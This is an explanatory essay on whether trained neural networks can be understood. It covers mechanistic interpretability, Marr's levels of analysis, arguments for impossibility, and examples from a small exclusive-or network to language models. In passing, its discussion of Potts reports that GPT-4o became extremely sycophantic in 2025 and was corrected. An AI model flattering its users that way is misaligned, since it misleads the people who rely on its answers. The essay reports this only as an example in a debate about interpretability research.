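# Can neural networks be understood? The arguments that they cannot, and how to test them

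## What does it mean to understand a neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small units, each of which takes in numbers, does a little arithmetic and passes a number on. Engineers choose the network's overall shape. An automatic procedure called training then adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Neural networks can translate text, write software and predict the shapes of proteins, but the people who build them mostly cannot explain how the networks do it. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts. Some critics hold that large trained networks have no explanation that a human could understand, while many researchers in the field expect to find one with better methods.

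Part of the difficulty is that people mean different things by "understand". *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) finds that machine learning papers use the related word "interpretable" for several distinct ideas, often without defining it. Someone who says nobody understands language models and someone who says researchers understand parts of them may therefore both be right.

### A network with nine numbers

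Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, work through a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, two "hidden" units (hidden only in that they sit between input and output) and one output unit. Its task is "exclusive or": given two inputs that are each 0 or 1, produce 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called a bias, and replaces any negative result with zero. With the textbook's numbers filled in, the whole network is

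h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = max(0, h₁ − 2h₂)

The four input weights are all 1, the output weights are 1 and −2, and the three biases are 0, −1 and 0.

| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first hidden unit counts how many inputs are on. The second stays at zero unless both are on. The output unit takes the count and, when both inputs are on, subtracts two, leaving zero.

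An explanation of a network is faithful when it matches what the network computes, including on inputs other than those used to find the explanation. "It computes exclusive or" matches the network on those four inputs but doesn't cover others, such as 0.5 and 0.5, for which the output is 1. A more faithful description, which covers every possible input, is that the network adds its inputs, and its output is zero for any sum up to 0, rises with the sum until the sum reaches 1, then falls back to zero at 2 and stays there.

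This example illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. The weights, which usually include the biases, are the numbers a network learns in training and keeps fixed in use, though here the textbook stipulates them. The activations are the values of h₁, h₂ and y, which the network computes for each input. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. One feature is "both inputs are on", which the second hidden unit represents by itself. Another is "exactly one input is on", which the network represents with the combination h₁ − 2h₂, a direction in the two-dimensional space of hidden activations, rather than with a single hidden unit. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable piece of its computation. For example, the second hidden unit and the weights leading into it form a small circuit that detects when both inputs are on.

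Researchers use the word "feature" sometimes for a property of the input and sometimes for the part of the network that represents that property, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out. Using "feature" only for the property, and "direction" or "unit" for the part that represents it, avoids this confusion.

### From nine numbers to billions

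A language model is the same sort of object with a more complex structure. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through many layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear steps. It then produces a probability for every token that could come next. To write, it picks one, adds it to the text and runs again. It has billions of weights. Training starts them at roughly random values, then repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

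*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) lists what people decide before training a network: the number of layers, the number of units in each layer, how the units connect, the arithmetic each unit performs, the measure of error and the learning algorithm. Kästner and Crook are interested in the structure that emerges after these choices are made.

A developer can inspect every part of a trained network, but that access alone does not produce an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, stress how odd such full access is for a science. Researchers who have it know the architecture and every weight, can compute the output for any input, and can change any number in the middle of a run and repeat the experiment exactly. A biologist in the same position would know every reaction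 in every cell of the body. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) note in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that many leading developers do not release their weights, so outsiders have less access.

### What there is to understand

A person might want to understand how a network is trained. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) treats this as a separate problem from understanding the finished network. It argues that designers can watch every weight change and still not know why the training run went as it did. One of its examples is grokking, in which a network rather suddenly starts to get new examples right long after it has memorised its training examples. Lipton notes that mathematicians can prove training will settle on a single solution for linear models, which only add up weighted inputs, but he knew of no comparable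 guarantee for deep networks.

The whole trained model is a different target. Kästner and Crook want a "holistic" explanation of it, meaning an account of its entire functional organisation. They distinguish this from methods the literature calls "global". For example, a chart of how a model's output varies, on average, with one input is global because it concerns the model as a whole, but it leaves out nearly everything about how the model works. In 2024 they judged that no existing method came close to providing a holistic explanation.

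Most research has a narrower goal, which is to explain one behaviour. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues trained language models with most of their weights forced to zero, then looked for the smallest circuit that could still perform each of several simple tasks. These circuits were roughly sixteen times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" models with similar training scores. Deleting a circuit's few units while leaving the rest of the network intact badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient. This explains how a model does one task, but not what the rest of its weights are for. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and reports that a substantial share of the nonzero ones can be explained individually. The same does not hold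 in dense models, which are the kind people mostly use.

Last, we might want to understand a single output, such as why a model turned down a particular loan application. A popular method, LIME, fits a simple stand-in model to the network's behaviour around one decision to identify which parts of the input mattered. This can be useful but may not explain why those parts mattered. Kästner and Crook describe CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, which would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Highlighting the label correctly identifies the decisive part of the picture, but doesn't explain why a written word should outweigh a visible apple. Researchers found the reason by looking inside the model, where some units respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Knowing this, they could easily predict the model's mistakes with other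 labels.

### What would count as success

The CLIP finding succeeded as a prediction, which is only one of the marks that people use.

Understanding a neural network can also mean having a short description of it. On the account that Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt, a person understands something when they have an explanation that compresses it, so that they could regenerate the observations without a full list of them. The description must also be in a form that somebody can use, since a zip file compresses a document without helping anyone understand it.

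Anyone with a copy of a network can predict its output perfectly by running it, so prediction needs a qualification too. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach practical goals such as control. This definition excludes prediction that comes only from running the network, but it includes people who can steer a network without being able to predict what it will do next. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) is stricter, at least about deep scientific understanding, which it says requires prediction and more.

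The best-known example of intervention involves the Golden Gate Bridge. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes how Templeton and colleagues in 2024 found a direction in a language model's activations that represented the bridge. They found it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. When they strengthened that direction, the model kept writing about the bridge. This is good evidence that the direction affects what the model writes, but much weaker evidence about how the rest of the network uses it.

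The most demanding mark of understanding is a guarantee, a proof that something holds for every input of some kind. For the nine-number network, we can prove that the output never exceeds 1, because it is zero when the inputs sum to less than 0, equals the sum when that lies between 0 and 1, and is below 1 for any larger sum. Testing could not establish this, since there are infinitely many pairs of inputs. Kästner and Crook observe that large networks often have far too many realistic inputs to test them all.

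### Who has to understand

Lipton's strictest test is whether an unaided person, given the input and the weights, could work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A person could do this for the small network in under a minute. For a model with ten billion weights that uses each weight once per token, someone doing one multiplication a second would need more than three hundred years to produce a single token. But this is a test of size, and Lipton points out that very large linear models and deep decision trees, which have a reputation for being interpretable, can do worse on it than a compact neural network.

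Understanding a neural network is a more achievable goal for a field of specialists with instruments, computers and a shared literature. Kästner and Crook take biology as their model, where knowledge of an organism builds up through coordinated experiments. They also call a system opaque to an agent who lacks knowledge of whatever in it matters for that agent's purposes, so the same network can be opaque to a regulator and fairly clear to the engineer who debugs it. Williams and colleagues similarly distinguish explanations for lay audiences from explanations for theorists, and place mechanistic interpretability with the latter.

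The third candidate is an AI. Sharkey and colleagues already discuss automating parts of interpretability research, and *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) asks whether a deep learning system could meet philosophical criteria for understanding something else. If an AI did understand another network, what people gained would depend on whether it could give them an explanation they could check. If it could not, they would be in the position that Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe for anyone consulting an oracle, with only outside reasons for belief, such as a good track record. Those reasons might well be enough to decide whether to deploy the network, but people still would not know how it works.

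### The missing level

In practice, people can understand a network in one of these senses but not in another, as with GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. McCoy and colleagues, whose work Ku and colleagues summarise, reasoned from the training objective alone. Because GPT-4 learned mainly by predicting the next token, they expected it to do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where commonness is irrelevant. When they asked it to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, a number that people write less often. On a simple cipher, it decoded 51% of likely sentences and 13% of unlikely word sequences.

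GPT-4 is an old model, and these figures can't be applied to current ones, though they are still an excellent illustration. McCoy and colleagues used a one-sentence description of a behaviour to correctly predict a pattern of errors that few people would have guessed. But they could not explain how GPT-4 counts, identify which weights to change to make it count better, or guarantee how it would do on any particular list.

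Marr (1982), a neuroscientist who studied vision, distinguished three levels at which a machine can be understood, and explained them with a supermarket cash register. The first level is the goal. The register adds, and addition is the right operation because, for example, the order in which goods are rung up should not change the bill. The second level is the algorithm and the way the machine represents numbers. The register might use decimal digits and add them from the right, carrying where needed. The third level is the implementation, such as wires or gears. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register on different hardware. Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected, with many options at each, so knowing the goal does not determine the algorithm.

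The small network bears him out. Here is another with the same layout:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
y = h₁ + h₂

This network and the textbook's have the same goal but use different algorithms. They give the same answers on the four inputs in the table, but this one compares its inputs, while the textbook's counts them. When the inputs are 0.5 and 0.5, the textbook's network gives 1 and this one gives 0.

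The algorithm is usually the level missing from our understanding of a neural network, because nobody can read it off an implementation with billions of weights, as anyone could with a handful. At the level above, people wrote the training objective themselves. At the level below, the implementation is matrix multiplication on computer chips, about which, Ayonrinde and Jaburi say, researchers know essentially everything. In ordinary software a programmer would have chosen the algorithm, but here training produced it. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, observe that without interpretation only a trivial answer is available at this level: the representations are lists of numbers, and the algorithm is to run the network from input to output. They divide the work of interpretation into finding what the network represents and finding what operations it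 performs on those representations.

The middle level can surprise researchers even when they know both outer levels completely. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. The task was trivial to state and researchers could inspect every weight, but they only worked out afterwards that the network's method used Fourier transforms, the mathematics of breaking a signal into waves.

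For a language model, the top level is also harder to specify than it looks. The training goal of predicting the next token does not specify what problem a group of units in the fortieth layer is solving while the model counts letters or translates a sentence. Researchers have to work out both that smaller problem and the algorithm that solves it.

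## How does an argument that understanding is impossible differ from evidence that it has not happened?

The claim that nobody could understand large neural networks covers every possible method, including those that nobody has invented yet, while the claim that nobody understands them now covers only what researchers have managed so far.

People have confused the two before. In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that we would never be able "by any means" to study the chemical composition of the stars. His reason, as AIP's *Comte's Bad Prediction* quotes it, was that astronomers could only look at stars, and he thought looking could reveal their shapes, sizes and motions but not what they were made of. Comte was right that no astronomer had yet worked out what a star was made of, but within a generation, as AIP recounts, scientists proved him wrong by splitting starlight into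 its colours and finding the marks that particular elements leave in it.

The claim that no one understands a network can be confused with the claim that no one could. The 2016 Nautilus magazine article *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable* describes an IBM researcher who built a network for an insurance company and could not explain it to the client, who had no training in machine learning. The article adds that training might not have helped. The client did not understand the network, and perhaps no expert did either, but it doesn't follow that no expert ever could. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a system opaque to someone who does not know everything relevant about it, and essentially opaque to someone who cannot. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) adopts these definitions as a starting point.

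### The form of the argument

An argument that understanding is impossible in principle has to look something like this:

1. Trained neural networks have some property P.
2. No method, present or future, can give anyone understanding, in a stated sense S, of a system with property P.
3. Therefore nobody can understand trained neural networks in sense S.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to deny a premise or show that S is not a kind of understanding anyone needs.

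Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, specifies every part of the argument. His sense S is an explanation that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible, and his property P is dependence on a very large number of factors. Suppose a network weighs a hundred facts about a mortgage applicant. Listing all hundred with their weights would tell the applicant very little, but listing only the two most important would be inaccurate because the other 98 counted too. Yampolskiy limits his conclusion to some decisions of very advanced AI, and says that simple systems, such as a tic-tac-toe program, are perfectly explainable.

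The weak point in Yampolskiy's argument is its standard of 100% accuracy. Hardly any scientific explanation meets that standard, and even good explanations of why bridges fall down do not. Someone could accept the argument's conclusion and still expect researchers to understand networks well enough to predict most of their failures.

Other writers use the phrase "in principle" without supplying the second premise. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) holds that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in principle as well as in practice, partly because they form their own models of the patterns in the data. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) similarly argues that we cannot know which algorithm a deep network implements, because the algorithm develops autonomously during training. This explains why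 nobody knows the algorithm when training ends, but it does not rule out finding it later, as researchers did for the network that learned clock arithmetic. The algorithms in larger networks may be impossible to find, but if so, there must be some reason other than that nobody wrote them.

### Three tests

An argument that no neural network can be understood must apply even to the nine-number network for "exclusive or", which a person can understand by working through it on paper. Such an argument is either wrong or uses "understand" in an unusual sense. An argument about only some networks has to show that they include the ones people use. Even if mathematicians proved that some network has no explanation shorter than a million pages, every network anyone has trained could still have a short one. The most serious arguments therefore start from facts about what training tends to produce.

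It also matters whether an argument is about the trained network or about the process of training it. Stein and Raidl argue that some sources of opacity in training may be irreducible, because training depends sensitively on the starting weights and the data, and feeds its own results back into each new step. Engineers could not remove these features without changing how networks learn. But a feature that can't be removed can still be understood, just as physicists understand friction fairly well even though they can't remove it from a car's brakes.

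*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, finds that analyses often identify one pathway behind a behaviour but miss others, that they scale poorly to large models, and that finding a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour. These are serious problems with existing methods. How much we can infer from them about future methods depends on how likely we think it is that attempts would have failed so far even if success were possible.

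A decade of failure is weaker evidence that understanding is impossible if failure was likely anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts with a 50% probability that understanding is impossible. If a decade of failure would be 80% likely even if understanding were possible, because it is very hard, then seeing that failure should raise their probability of impossibility to only about 56%. If failure would be just 20% likely in that case, their probability should rise to about 83%.

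*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) answers a version of this objection, that if a theory of how networks learn existed, researchers would have found it by now. It replies that deep learning's practical success is recent, that this success has given researchers many new phenomena to study, that the field is much bigger than it was, and that major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop. These are, in effect, arguments for the 80% figure, because they are reasons to expect that researchers would not have found a theory yet even if one exists.

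An argument that networks with property P cannot be understood in sense S fails if someone comes to understand one such network in that sense. A defender can always reply that the network was too simple to count or that the understanding was not real. But if they say this about every example, no observation could count against their claim, and it is no longer a claim about networks.

Optimists have the same problem. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" as a conjecture, without arguing that it is true. The strong form is that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence of a suitable class, given enough time, good explanations and tools. The weak form is that they can understand most of it. A single vital "alien concept", which a machine relies on but nobody could translate into human terms, would refute the strong form. To refute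 the weak form, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi think interpretability needs, a sceptic would have to show that most of the important behaviour is beyond us. But nobody can tell an alien concept from one that has yet to be translated, and an optimist can always say that more time is needed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also leave the class of intelligences undefined, so at present nobody could prove or refute either form.

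### An essay that argues both ways

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for the website AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that mechanistic interpretability should get fewer resources. They support this with general arguments about what kind of thing a network is and with a list of the field's disappointments.

The general arguments begin with complexity. AI models have huge numbers of parts joined by weak, nonlinear connections, and scientists rarely study such systems from the smallest parts up. Meteorologists, for example, explain storms quite well in terms of pressure and fronts, without tracing every molecule in the atmosphere. To show that understanding is impossible, the argument would also need the premise that systems this complex cannot be understood. Hendrycks and Hiscott say only that complex systems "cannot easily be reduced to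 simple mechanisms", so the argument only counts against starting with parts that are too small. Whether mechanistic interpretability does so is debatable, because features and circuits are usually patterns across many units, and so not much like single molecules.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from tacit knowledge. Drivers often cannot say why they chose one parking space over the next, and if people cannot spell out their own reasoning, it seems ambitious to expect a step-by-step account of an AI's. But this argument concerns what a system can report about itself. People cannot report how they judge distance by eye, yet vision scientists have learned a lot about it by experiment. Hendrycks and Hiscott make a stronger point when they say it is only an assumption that AI reasoning consists of processes humans can grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who take the opposite side, agree that this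 assumption is unproven.

The argument from compression comes closest to a full argument that understanding is impossible. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour. They add that any summary would lose the rare cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer, and that the risks often lie in these cases. If a network has no short description that keeps those cases, no future method will find one. But they write only that explanation "may be intractable", which is weaker than saying it is impossible.

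The rest of their case is empirical. They review five lines of work, from pictures made in 2015 of what single units respond to, through to sparse autoencoders, and conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". This is a judgement about particular methods up to May 2025, and later results could overturn it. A claim about one method can easily become a claim about a whole field, as two versions of the essay show. According to the newsletter version, Google DeepMind had announced that it was deprioritising its work on mechanistic interpretability. According to the website version, DeepMind researchers were deprioritising sparse autoencoders, their leading approach. This narrower claim fits the evidence the essay goes on to cite.

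A record of failure may be enough to support their practical conclusion, because a funder can stop paying for something without proof that it is impossible.

Hendrycks and Hiscott don't think that networks are beyond all understanding either. They reject bottom-up analysis and favour "representation engineering", a top-down approach that looks for patterns of activity across many units and then strengthens or suppresses them, for example to make a model more honest. Models often behave much the same after someone removes entire layers, which they take to suggest that the organisation of the parts matters more than any single part. The patterns they study are much like the Golden Gate Bridge direction, which researchers found with a sparse autoencoder, so the disagreement is largely about whether to break such patterns into smaller parts. If complexity ruled out every kind of explanation,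 it would also rule out the ones that representation engineering offers.

### Does it help that people built them?

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a discussion paper for a meeting of researchers, answers six objections that he often hears. Five of them are about whether interpretability is worth doing:

- Some critics say analysis is overrated, because engineers make progress by trying things. Potts replies that structural engineers still need models of wind.
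- Others say interpretability is only analysis by definition, which he thinks defines the field too narrowly.
- To the complaint that it has not improved AI, he answers with cases where it has, including an image classifier from 2013.
- The "Bitter Lesson", an idea from the computer scientist Rich Sutton, is that scaling up simple systems beats building human knowledge into them. Potts replies that interpretability can also improve simple, scalable designs, as when researchers studied how language models keep track of word order and found a better way to do it.
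- On safety he largely concedes. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its later training and its instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to find a circuit.

All five objections could be correct about a network that researchers understood perfectly.

The remaining objection is that interpretability "cannot be achieved in any meaningful sense". Its proponents usually argue that the best models must be the least interpretable, or that faithful explanations become too complex to be useful as systems grow. Potts replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built, so they should be much easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up trying to understand. He concedes that current approaches might fail.

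His reply is weaker than it sounds. A network is closed in that its output depends only on its input and its weights. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the model from the system around it, which may include search tools, other models and a random choice of each token, and it is the system that acts in the world. Determinism makes experiments repeatable, but something deterministic, such as a printed table of a billion random digits, may still have no short explanation.

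"Designed and built" is the most doubtful part. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, take this argument much further than Potts does. They argue that we already understand networks because we built their structure, know what they are for and know what function we asked them to approximate. They add that experts understand all computational systems, from pendulums to databases, even though these systems behave in ways we cannot predict. They are right that understanding does not require perfect prediction. But structure, purpose and target function belong to Marr's top and bottom levels. Their list leaves out the algorithm, which people wrote for a database but not for a network.

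People built the training procedure. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) observes that this procedure, which students often program themselves in a first course, is not mysterious, but that the trained network is still opaque. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that networks are grown rather than built. People who study networks are therefore more like biologists than engineers, though they have extraordinary access to what they study.

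That access does defeat scepticism based on the claim that the relevant facts are hidden. Simon and colleagues make this point about training and conclude that the main obstacle is complexity. Potts's reply does not remove that obstacle.

The same fact about networks can serve in either kind of argument. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, among the field's current challenges. It also notes that researchers can assign several interpretations to one circuit. Either problem becomes an argument for impossibility only with the further premise that no method could get around it. The main arguments, and the premise that each most depends on, are:

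| Argument | Type | Key premise |
|---|---|---|
| A network is just numbers | In principle, all networks | Arithmetic contains nothing further to understand |
| Networks are too complex | In principle, large trained networks | No short description keeps what matters about the behaviour |
| Features overlap (superposition) | In principle, or about current methods | No method can reliably separate the overlapping features |
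| The computation has no shortcut | In principle, some networks | If only running a process reveals its outcome, nobody can explain it |
| Theorems show that explaining networks is hard | In principle, worst cases | The networks people train are as hard as the worst cases |
| Many explanations fit one network | In principle | If several explanations fit equally well, none is the right one |
| Brains have resisted explanation | Analogy | Networks share whatever makes brains hard to explain |
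| Large software outgrows its programmers | Analogy | Networks are like large programs in the ways that matter |
| Methods have disappointed so far | Empirical | Past methods are a good guide to future ones |

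## If a network is just numbers, is there anything in it to understand?

A trained network is a long list of numbers, plus instructions for multiplying and adding them. People who call it "just matrix multiplication" may mean that anyone who knows the arithmetic already knows how the network works, so nothing is left to explain. Or they may mean that numbers have no meaning, so a researcher who finds a representation of a bridge or a chessboard in them has read it into them. These two claims need different replies.

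Guest and colleagues come close to the first claim. Each unit in a network does much the same calculation as logistic regression, a standard and well-understood statistical method. If we understand one unit, they ask, "what is the difference when there are many hundreds or thousands?" They make one exception, for the data that a network has stored.

ADD / XOR / ROL's *A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs* (2025), a blog post published under the name Halvar Flake, makes a version of the second claim. Flake describes a text as a path through a space of many dimensions, and a language model as a function that extends the path, "just MatMul with interspersed nonlinearities" (MatMul is matrix multiplication). Flake argues that concepts such as ethics and goals "do not apply to functions or other mathematical objects". This is an objection to talk of minds, and Flake could still accept that a network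 represents something simpler, such as a bridge. In the Humanist Discussion Group's *repetition vs intelligence* (2025), an email exchange, a contributor goes further and calls the idea that language models represent meanings a "fairy story".

The network for exclusive or is enough to answer Guest and colleagues' question. Suppose a single unit, computing max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), had to do the whole job. To give 0 when both inputs are 0, b must be 0 or less. To give 1 when either input is 1 and the other is 0, each weight must equal 1 − b. When both inputs are 1, the output is then 2(1 − b) + b = 2 − b, which is at least 2 when it should be 0. So no single unit of this kind can compute exclusive or, although three together can. We also can't tell from how one unit works whether a group of them counts its inputs, like the textbook's network, or compares them, like the other network with the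 same layout.

### Leibniz's mill

In *Monadology*, which he began in 1714, Leibniz imagined a machine that could think and perceive, enlarged until a person could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find "only parts that work upon one another", and nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to something simple, with no parts. In the modern version of this argument, we look inside a neural network, find only weights, multiplication and addition, and conclude that it contains no concepts.

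*Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited* argues that the mill adds no premise. The image only makes vivid that a mechanical explanation can use nothing but sizes, shapes and motions. The argument rests on the premise that these could never explain perception, and on a principle Leibniz had held since his youth, that a body has only the properties that follow from its nature.

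On one reading, Leibniz expects readers to accept the premise because they can't see how wheels could add up to a perception. But he wrote in 1702 that failing to conceive of something does not prove it impossible when the difficulty "is only one of imagination". On another reading, he has a better reason, which is that he defined perception as a state that represents many things in one undivided thing, and a machine can always be divided. If that was his reason, the argument is about what a perceiver has to be. It doesn't support the claim that networks contain no features or algorithms, since neither has to be indivisible.

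A visitor to a real mill would also see only parts pushing one another. But by following the motion from the sails to the millstones, the visitor could work out that the mill grinds grain, even though the grinding is not one of its parts.

### A peg and two holes

A defender of the first claim can appeal to the complete list of weights instead of single units, since the full list does determine the network's output for every input. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam answered an argument of this kind in *Philosophy and Our Mental Life* (1975). He describes a board with two holes, a square one an inch across and a round one an inch in diameter, and a solid cube with sides of fifteen-sixteenths of an inch. He asks why the cube goes through the square hole but not the round one.

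One way to answer is to treat the cube and the board as lattices of atoms, calculate what happens on every possible trajectory, and report that the cube never gets through the round hole. Another is to note that both objects are rigid, that the cube's face is narrower than the square hole, and that the face's diagonal, about 1.33 inches, is wider than the round hole. Putnam thought the atomic calculation was either no explanation or a terrible one, because it hides the few relevant facts among a huge number of irrelevant ones.

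That may be too harsh, since the calculation does show why this cube gets stuck. But someone who had done the calculation for a wooden cube would have to redo it for a steel one, while the geometric explanation applies to both.

Explanations of networks can be general in the same way. In the exclusive-or network, suppose we multiply the two weights and the bias leading into the second hidden unit by 10, and change that unit's output weight from −2 to −0.2. This changes four of the network's nine numbers but leaves its output the same for every input. The explanation that the network counts its inputs and subtracts two when both are on applies to both versions and infinitely many others, while a list of weights describes only one.

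### Counting the bits in a striped picture

Nobody doubts that the shape of Putnam's cube is real, but the patterns researchers report in networks are much harder to see, and people who make the second claim doubt that they exist. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett proposed a way to tell whether a pattern is real.

His example is a picture made of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row has ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which produces five black bars. Random noise then flips some of the dots. Sending the picture at one bit per dot takes 900 bits. Instead, you could send the rule for the bars and a list of the dots that break it.

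Dennett leaves out the arithmetic. Suppose stating the rule takes 50 bits, an invented figure. Picking out one dot from 900 takes 10 bits, because 9 bits can distinguish only 512. If 1% of the dots break the rule, there are 9 exceptions, and the total is 50 + 90 = 140 bits, less than a sixth of the 900-bit raw list. If 10% break it, the 90 exceptions alone take 900 bits, so using the rule saves nothing, though anyone looking at the picture would still see stripes.

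A better code rescues the stripes. It marks every dot as keeping or breaking the rule, and spends very few bits on long runs of the commoner mark. When a fraction p of the dots break the rule at random, the fewest bits per dot that such a code can average is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is about 0.47 when p is 10%, or 422 bits for the whole picture. With the 50 bits for the rule added, the totals are:

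| Dots that break the rule | Raw list | Rule and listed exceptions | Rule and best code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 140 | 123 |
| 10% | 900 | 950 | 472 |
| 25% | 900 | 2,300 | 780 |
| 50% | 900 | 4,550 | 950 |

Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the raw list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Two of his pictures have 25% noise, and describing either one by its stripes still takes 120 fewer bits than listing every dot. At 50% noise, a dot is as likely to break the stripe rule as to follow it, so stating the rule doesn't shorten the description.

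This is a reply to the charge of projection, because it means a pattern can exist without anyone seeing it. If we rewrote the dots in base 16, with each digit standing for four dots, the stripes would be very hard to spot because groups of four don't line up with groups of ten, but the short description would still exist. We also can't make random dots compressible by taking an interest in them. Someone could try to cheat by naming one random picture "F" and sending only the letter, but Dennett points out that the scheme has to work for any picture. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible pictures, so giving each its own name takes 900 bits.

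The blogger Sean Goedecke makes a similar point about probes, which are small programs that researchers train to read a concept off a network's activations. A row of zeros "contains" all the prime numbers if you pick out the right positions, but the primes come from how you chose the positions. A powerful enough probe can likewise find almost any concept in a model, whether or not it is there, so researchers keep their probes weak.

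Philosophers still disagree about the exact criterion for a real pattern. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) objects that the way data scientists work undermines the usual justification for Dennett's test. Martínez and a co-author still tie the criterion to compression, but define it using conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that can produce one set of data from another. Dennett accepts that a simple pattern with many exceptions and a complicated one with few can both be real, which leaves open what to do when many explanations fit one network.

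### When the arithmetic hides nothing

Dennett's second example, the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, bears on the first claim because it is a world whose entire physics fits in a sentence. It is a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on, and every other cell is off. The rule and the state of every cell are visible, so anyone with enough patience can predict the future of the grid perfectly.

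But people who know the rule may not know about gliders. A glider is a group of five cells that reappears every four steps, shifted one cell diagonally. It crosses the grid although the cells themselves never move, and a person who knows this can predict where it will be in four hundred steps without computing the steps in between. Gliders and similar objects can serve as the parts of a general-purpose computer, though one that also reproduces itself would need about ten trillion cells. Dennett says that if a computer in the grid were playing chess, we could guess its next move by asking which move was best. Otherwise, we would have to update trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps.

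The rule for single cells always holds, but the shortcut's predictions at these levels are only usually right, because stray debris can break up a glider and the chess program may play badly.

Williams and colleagues find the same layering in biology. A neuron's firing may be a basic step in an explanation of how an animal sees, while another explanation describes how the firing itself is produced by channels opening and closing in the cell's membrane. They argue that neither level is more truly the mechanism than the other, and that which one a researcher needs depends on the question.

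### The redescription fallacy

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) argue that many critics commit the "redescription fallacy", which is to conclude that a system cannot have some capacity because it can also be described in simpler terms, such as linear algebra or next-token prediction. By that reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony, since it is only hammers striking strings, and a brain could not think, since it is only neurons firing. To support their conclusion, critics need evidence that nothing built from such operations could have the capacity.

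*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, 2024) defends a similar view of the training objective. Engineers built these models to predict tokens, but that fact alone doesn't answer simple questions about their output, because it is equally true of a model's good answers and its bad ones.

Flake anticipates the comparison with brains and replies that human thought is different. It involves hormones and a vast flow of sensory input, evolution shaped it over hundreds of millions of years, and nobody can calculate the probability that a person will say a given sentence, whereas anyone can for a language model. These differences are real and may matter a lot for consciousness, but they do not show that mathematical functions can be described only in low-level terms. Flake asks whether a meteorologist worries that a weather simulation will wake up. A meteorologist presumably does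 not, but can still identify a storm in the simulation, even though it is also just numbers.

A higher-level description of a network can still be wrong even if an argument against it is bad. Millière and Buckner discuss a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, whose programmers had stored a sensible reply to everything a questioner might say. It would seem intelligent while only retrieving stored replies. Millière and Buckner suggest assuming at first that a language model works like this, then seeing whether the evidence refutes it. A chess network might look several moves ahead or recall similar positions, and it would do either through matrix multiplication. We usually can't tell which it does from its size, design and training data.

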